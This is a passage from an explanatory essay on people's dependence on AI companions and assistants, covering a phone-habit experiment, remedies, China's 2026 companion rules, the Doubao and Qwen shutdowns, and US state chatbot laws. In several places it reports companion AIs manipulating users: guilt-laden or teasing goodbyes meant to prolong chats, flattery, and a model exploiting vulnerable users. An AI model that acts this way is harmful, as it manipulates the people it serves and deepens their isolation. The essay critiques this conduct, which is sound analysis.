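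The researchers randomly chose a quarter of the participants to receive a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and told them three weeks in advance. Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately.

| | Change in daily use compared with people who didn't get the bonus or tool |
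|---|---|
| Bonus, while it was paid | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus, first three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Bonus, next three weeks | −12 minutes |
| Time-limit tool, over 12 weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

People who were paid to use their phones less kept using them less after the payments stopped, so use was habit-forming, as Becker and Murphy would expect. The participants had predicted this correctly, so they evidently knew about the habit, yet they barely cut back in the three weeks before the bonus began. That reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits, and may have been zero.

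Participants' use of time limits is further evidence against the rational theory, since someone following their own plan has no use for a tool that stops them. Without being paid to, 78% of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues represent poor self-control as a temptation, γ, which makes each minute of use seem more valuable at the time than it did in advance. Becker and Murphy's theory is the special case in which γ is zero and people pay full attention to their habits. Using the temptation that best fits the experiment, Allcott and colleagues calculate that poor self-control causes 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the measured saving of 22 minutes from the limits, because giving in today also strengthens tomorrow's habit.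 Unlike that measurement, the 48 minutes depends on the model's assumptions.

The participants were not typical Americans, the pandemic had just begun, and the researchers guided people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. The result also varied widely. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the average loss at only $4.62 per person over three weeks and stress that people can overuse something and still gain a lot from it.

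Allcott and colleagues' reasoning also applies to chatbots, though their 31% figure should not be used for them. They say that a habit alone need not be harmful. They call a feature addictive, rather than merely engaging, if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is available. To test whether a companion app's late-night messages are addictive, someone could let users decide each morning whether to receive them.

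### A programmer, a companion user and a patient

The first two cases are hypothetical. One is a programmer who turns down any job that bans AI, and the other is a lonely man who talks to one AI companion every night and has stopped answering his friends' messages. The third is Patient 6, the real woman who said of her epilepsy implant that "it became me". The table gives the most likely answers, though the details of the first two cases could change them.

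| | Programmer | Companion user | Implant patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the preference adjust to lost options? | Only if his skill has faded | Quite possibly | No, she gained options |
| Does the person approve of the desire? | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Would they disown it on learning its history? | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| Are they at someone's mercy? | Slightly, as he can switch provider | Yes | Yes |
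| Does it support the rest of their life? | Mostly | Doubtful | Yes |
| Would they have limited it in advance? | Probably not | Perhaps | She agreed to its removal |

The tests come closest to agreeing about the companion user, but their results depend on facts that a questionnaire about attachment wouldn't reveal. If his friends drifted away before he decided that people weren't worth the trouble, he is like the fox. If he has always found company exhausting and would say so to anyone, his preference may be as much his own as a hermit's.

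They disagree most about the patient. She approved of her wish to keep the implant, nothing about its history was hidden from her, and it let her bake and shower safely. By the tests that look only at her desires, her dependence was no worse than a diabetic's dependence on insulin. But she was entirely at the mercy of a company that ran out of money. Pettit's idea explains why this was bad for her even while the implant worked, and it suggests guaranteeing that someone will maintain the device rather than reducing her attachment to it. Her case also shows a weakness in relying on advance choices, which Zhao and Lin argue may be less informed than later ones.

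If the programmer can still work alone, his refusal is an ordinary preference for good tools, and the spectacles comparison fits him well. If he can't, he has lost an ability that Nussbaum might want to protect, even if he approves of everything about his situation. How much that loss matters depends on how likely he is to need the ability and whether other people rely on him to catch the AI's mistakes.

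Ending a dependence may not help the person, even if the dependence is objectionable. The companion user might have been better off if he had never downloaded the app, but he could still be worse off if someone deleted it now. Becker and Murphy's remark about unhappy addicts may well be true of him, at least until he has friends to talk to again.

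## Practices, designs and laws that keep leaving possible

Each obstacle to leaving an AI needs its own remedy. A tool that moves the translator's stored preferences to a rival AI wouldn't make up for the practice she has lost, and a month of drafting by hand wouldn't make an attached user miss a companion AI any less. The evidence for most remedies is indirect, but governments have begun to require some of them.

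### Practising without the AI

Airlines have dealt with this problem the longest. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and since 2019 US airline pilots have had to practise some manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. Casner and colleagues tested Boeing 747 pilots and found that they had more trouble with navigation than with the controls, so practice should include the thinking as well as the flying by hand. A translator, for example, should practise deciding how to handle a difficult clause herself, because polishing the AI's draft doesn't exercise that skill.

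Nobody knows how much practice is enough. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people do 20% of their tasks without AI, and found a benefit. But in their capability equation, with the simulations' usual speeds of learning and forgetting, 20% only delays the loss. Under this rule, someone who starts with full capability loses half of it after about 33 time units, compared with 23 if they delegate everything. They would have to do about 54% of their tasks without AI to stay at half capability, and below about 38% their capability eventually almost disappears. Little evidence supports the equation, so neither the 20% nor these figures should become rules.

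People who are still learning can use an AI that gives hints instead of answers. This kind of AI did no detectable harm to the Turkish students' exam scores, but it works only if learners don't switch to an ordinary chatbot when the hints annoy them.

A trial period without the AI would show how dependent someone is. The translator could list every job she expects next month, then toss a coin for each to decide whether she may use the AI. She should finish the list before tossing any coins, because some of METR's developers held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. A colleague could then compare the drafts without knowing which ones had help. If the unaided drafts are as good and take only a little longer, she can leave but prefers not to. If they are much worse, she has probably lost some skill. She should also compare the first week with the fourth, since some of the early difference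 may be rustiness that soon passes.

### Warmth, goodbyes and reminders

Judging by the trial by Kirk and colleagues, making an AI less friendly by default would prevent only a small part of the attachment problem, but users would lose little except some enjoyment. A company could make a plain style the default and let users turn up the warmth, so that they would at least have chosen it.

The case for neutral goodbyes is stronger, because users would lose almost nothing if companion apps stopped using manipulative ones.

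Break reminders are popular with legislators. According to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Bores, a New York legislator, argued that reminding people they are talking to an AI interrupts the process of becoming attached. That may be true, but Soulmate's users knew their companions weren't people, and some still grieved for them. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, knowing that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its influence either.

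Timed reminders can also miss people who talk often but briefly. Ten 20-minute conversations add up to more than three hours, but might never trigger a three-hour reminder. Better evidence supports limits that people set for themselves, although it comes from the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which covered social media and web browsing rather than companions.

### Second opinions and company guidelines

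If an AI has influenced someone's judgement, they need a second opinion from a source other than that AI. The translator could ask a colleague whether the emails she wrote before she began checking them with the AI really were careless. None of the studies described here tested whether outside opinions help people judge their own dependence, but such opinions at least don't come from the AI they may depend on.

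Developers also tell their models not to encourage dependence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, has included guidance for them to support people's ties to the wider world and avoid fostering isolation or emotional reliance.

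The phrase "on reflection" has the same weakness as the philosophical tests based on approval, because a flattering AI can influence the reflection too. It also requires a model to guess what someone would think after considering their whole situation, when the model may have seen only a few messages.

OpenAI has published a measure of emotional reliance, which it describes as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. In difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of replies from an updated GPT-5 passed automated grading, compared with 50% from the previous version.

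This is a large improvement in the model's responses, but it doesn't show that users became less dependent. Companies could find out by giving the new version to a random group of users, keeping the rest on the old one, and asking both groups a few months later about their friendships and how they would feel without the chatbot. They should also report results for vulnerable users separately, since Williams and colleagues showed that a model can treat most people well and still exploit a few.

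### Notice before a model disappears

How much notice people need depends on what they have to do. The week that Soulmate's users got is enough time to download conversations, but a business built around one model could need months to test a replacement. People who are emotionally attached may want time to say goodbye. If Poonsiriwong and colleagues are right that hope keeps some people stuck, the company should also make clear that the date is final.

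Keeping old models available would spare people the loss, but it costs money and can keep an unsafe model in use. One compromise is to close an old model to new users and let existing adult users stay for a fixed period, unless the model has a serious safety fault. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that for as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released. This means the company could bring a retired model back later, but it doesn't let anyone talk to one while it is retired.

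### What China's rules require

China's Interim Measures deal directly with leaving. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The December draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered emotional interaction of any kind, so commentary based on it can make the rules seem broader than they are.

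Under the final rules, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated in full into Japanese (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), a provider must offer an easy way to exit. When a user asks to stop, by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat records. A provider that closes a service must tell users beforehand if it can, but the rules set no minimum notice period.

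Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a provider notices that a user seems overly dependent, it must show a prominent message that the replies come from an AI. Providers may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

China's rules on AI companions may not ban every service that induces emotional dependence, although news reports often say they do. City-Yuwa's translation describes a service that panders to users, induces dependence or addiction, and thereby damages their real relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also joins these elements with "and", but Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*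 (2026), on a Chinese government website, uses "or". Under the "and" reading, a companion that adults come to depend on breaks this rule only if it also panders to them and harms their relationships.

The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when someone's life or health has been harmed. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would hurt a large company much more. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

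### The Chinese shutdowns

Several big companies closed their companion features before regulators had shown how they would apply the rules. ByteDance's Doubao told users on 3 July that its custom characters would go offline on 15 July and that their data could not be recovered in the app after 15 October, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). A day later, Alibaba's Qwen gave users six days' notice that it would disable human-like and user-made characters on 10 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June.

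The measures don't tell companies to end companionship for adults. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba blamed the end of these features on uncertainty, because regulators hadn't yet published detailed standards. Lv dates the companies' notices to 3 June, probably a mistake for 3 July. Some users asked why the companies couldn't check people's ages instead. A likely reason is that companions were a small part of these apps and not worth risking a penalty. ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, a separate app for AI characters.

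ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. Other users uploaded old chats to different apps to try to revive their partners, or urged people to complain to the authorities by phone.

Losing an AI companion doesn't necessarily end the dependence on it. Sixth Tone reported on a woman surnamed Chen who exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao character she had based on her ex-boyfriend. The habit became an addiction and made it harder for her to get over him. After the shutdown, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform. Neither felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the original back.

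These reports naturally feature people who took the loss badly, so they can't show how many users simply stopped or whether anyone now spends more time with friends.

### What US states require

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and require providers to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors. On 28 October New York added a separate law on minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

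The table compares what China and four US states require about leaving.

| | Whom these rules protect | Ending a conversation | Reminders | Leaving the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | All users | Must stop when asked, without prolonging the chat | Time used, every two hours | Copies of chats, and notice of closure |
| California | Known minors | No specific rule | Take a break, every three hours | No specific rule |
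| New York, existing law | All users | No specific rule | Not human, at the start and every three hours | No specific rule |
| Oregon, from 2027 | Known or suspected minors | No simulated distress or guilt | Take a break, every three hours | No guilt over deleting an account |
| Washington, from 2027 | Known minors, and users of bots aimed at minors | No simulated distress or guilt | Not human, at the start and every hour | No guilt over deleting an account |
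| New York, from 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the provider hasn't checked | No emotional appeals | No specific rule | No specific rule |

California's break reminder, quoted in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, is for users the provider knows are minors. New York's older rule (New York State Senate, *Section 1702. Notifications*, 2025) covers adults, but its notification doesn't include a suggestion to take a break. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that California doesn't define continuous use, so it is unclear how long a user must pause before the count of continuous use restarts.

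The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes further. Providers must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing loneliness or causing guilt when a minor wants to end a chat, use the companion less or delete the account. They must also prevent it from giving rewards designed to maximize time spent. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has a similar rule about leaving, and also covers messages that discourage breaks or promote exclusive reliance on the AI for emotional support.

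Oregon's ban on using guilt would cover a companion that claims to need the user. It probably wouldn't cover a companion that hints it has one more thing to say, because the hint makes people curious rather than guilty. In the farewell experiments, that hint kept people in the conversation longest. China's rule should cover both tactics, since it prohibits prolonging the conversation by any means, and it protects adults as well.

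New York's new law regulates how chatbots relate to minors more than how they respond when a minor tries to leave. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), a version of the bill printed before the governor signed it, lists twelve features that providers may not offer minors, including flattery, claims to have emotions or a personal relationship with the user, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret. A chatbot also may not use personal matters that a minor mentioned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. If a teenager says on Monday that she is worried about her parents' divorce, the chatbot can't ask about the divorce on Tuesday.

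The evidence for this limit on memory is weak, since memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and the trial included only adults. The limit would also require a teenager with diabetes to explain her condition again each time she asked for advice about food. Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to say where normal responsiveness ends (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, so cautious providers may remove more than the law requires.

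### Whether adults need protecting

Some critics think such laws interfere too much in private life. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* says that in many ways these bills "seek to regulate loneliness". Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that AI had helped her when she moved there for her first job and had no friends her own age. Like many Chinese people, she suspects the government wants women to have more children instead of AI partners, though the measures don't mention birth rates.

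This objection is weak against rules on exit, export and notice. Someone who says goodbye has already decided to go, and a rule that lets them go respects that decision. The objection is much stronger against a ban on AI partners for adults, which China's measures don't impose. A reminder is somewhere in between, and could come with a setting that lets adults turn it off.

Restrictions also don't provide the company people were looking for. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers should explore how to support people who seek social comfort.

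### Detecting dependence without spying on people

Providers in China have to collect each user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. They must watch for signs of overdependence and crisis, and notify the contact if the user's life or health is in danger or they face a serious financial loss. Doing this reliably means analysing conversations that people may have thought were private. The measures also require providers to protect users' privacy, but the monitoring still conflicts with it.

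Monitoring would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of a service's million users are dependent, and its software flags 90% of them but also 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 dependent users and 49,500 others, so about 85% of the warnings would be mistakes. These mistakes would only annoy people if the warning were a pop-up, but could do real harm if it were a call to someone's mother.

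Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, think the measures identify vulnerable people too crudely and propose taking users' mental state into account. That might reduce mistakes, but providers would need even more sensitive information. The researcher Xin Yanyan says in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that regulators still have to work out how to balance users' autonomy with their protection.

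Laws that protect only minors involve a different kind of surveillance, because providers need to know who is a minor. In a comment titled *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the advocacy group Reason Foundation argues that the bill pushes companies towards age checks without explaining what they must do. New York requires age checks outright. At least one method must avoid government ID or let users stay anonymous, and providers must delete the data afterwards. The checks begin on 1 January, Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*.

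Most of the rules that help people leave don't require a company to know whether someone is dependent or how old they are. A company can end a chat when asked, provide a copy of it, or show a two-hour reminder without knowing either. If these rules applied to everyone, they would protect dependent users without anyone having to identify them.

### Assistants that people confide in

A law on companion apps may miss much of the emotional use of AI, because many people confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Oregon's definition covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue. An assistant that never asks such questions may fall outside the law, even if someone confides in it every night.

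Gluck thinks the broader definitions in California and Washington could cover general assistants, because they depend on what a system can do. Tobey and colleagues report that laws in five other states, including Colorado and Connecticut, cover any bot that simulates human conversation. New York's new law applies to almost any chatbot that gives continuing, adaptive replies, except those that can't discuss anything outside a narrow purpose.

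Broad definitions also have a drawback. A law that treats every assistant as a companion would cover people who, as Shi and colleagues describe, find emotional support in a chatbot without seeking it, but it would also show warnings to people who only want their grammar checked. A better approach might be to apply the rules on exit and export to every chatbot, and the restrictions on simulated affection only to chatbots that simulate it.

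### When the law takes the AI away

The Chinese shutdowns show that a rule meant to reduce dependence can cause the sudden loss that makes dependence so harmful. Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, which was a start, but the two don't share servers, and users doubted that their characters would be the same afterwards.

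Lawmakers could instead phase such rules in, first stopping companies from offering a feature to new users, then giving existing adult users several months and a working export tool before the feature closes. Regulators could publish their detailed standards before the rules take effect, so that companies don't have to guess what is required. A long transition would help all users without the individual reviews that Zhao and Lin propose for implants, which would be impractical for millions of chatbot users.

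New York may soon face a milder version of the same problem. From 1 January, chatbots there will have to stop claiming to be teenagers' friends and stop bringing up what teenagers confided in earlier conversations. The bill has no transition period for existing relationships, and providers have had 65 days to prepare since the governor signed it. Some of these teenagers may feel, as Replika's users did in 2023, that their companion is still there but no longer knows them.
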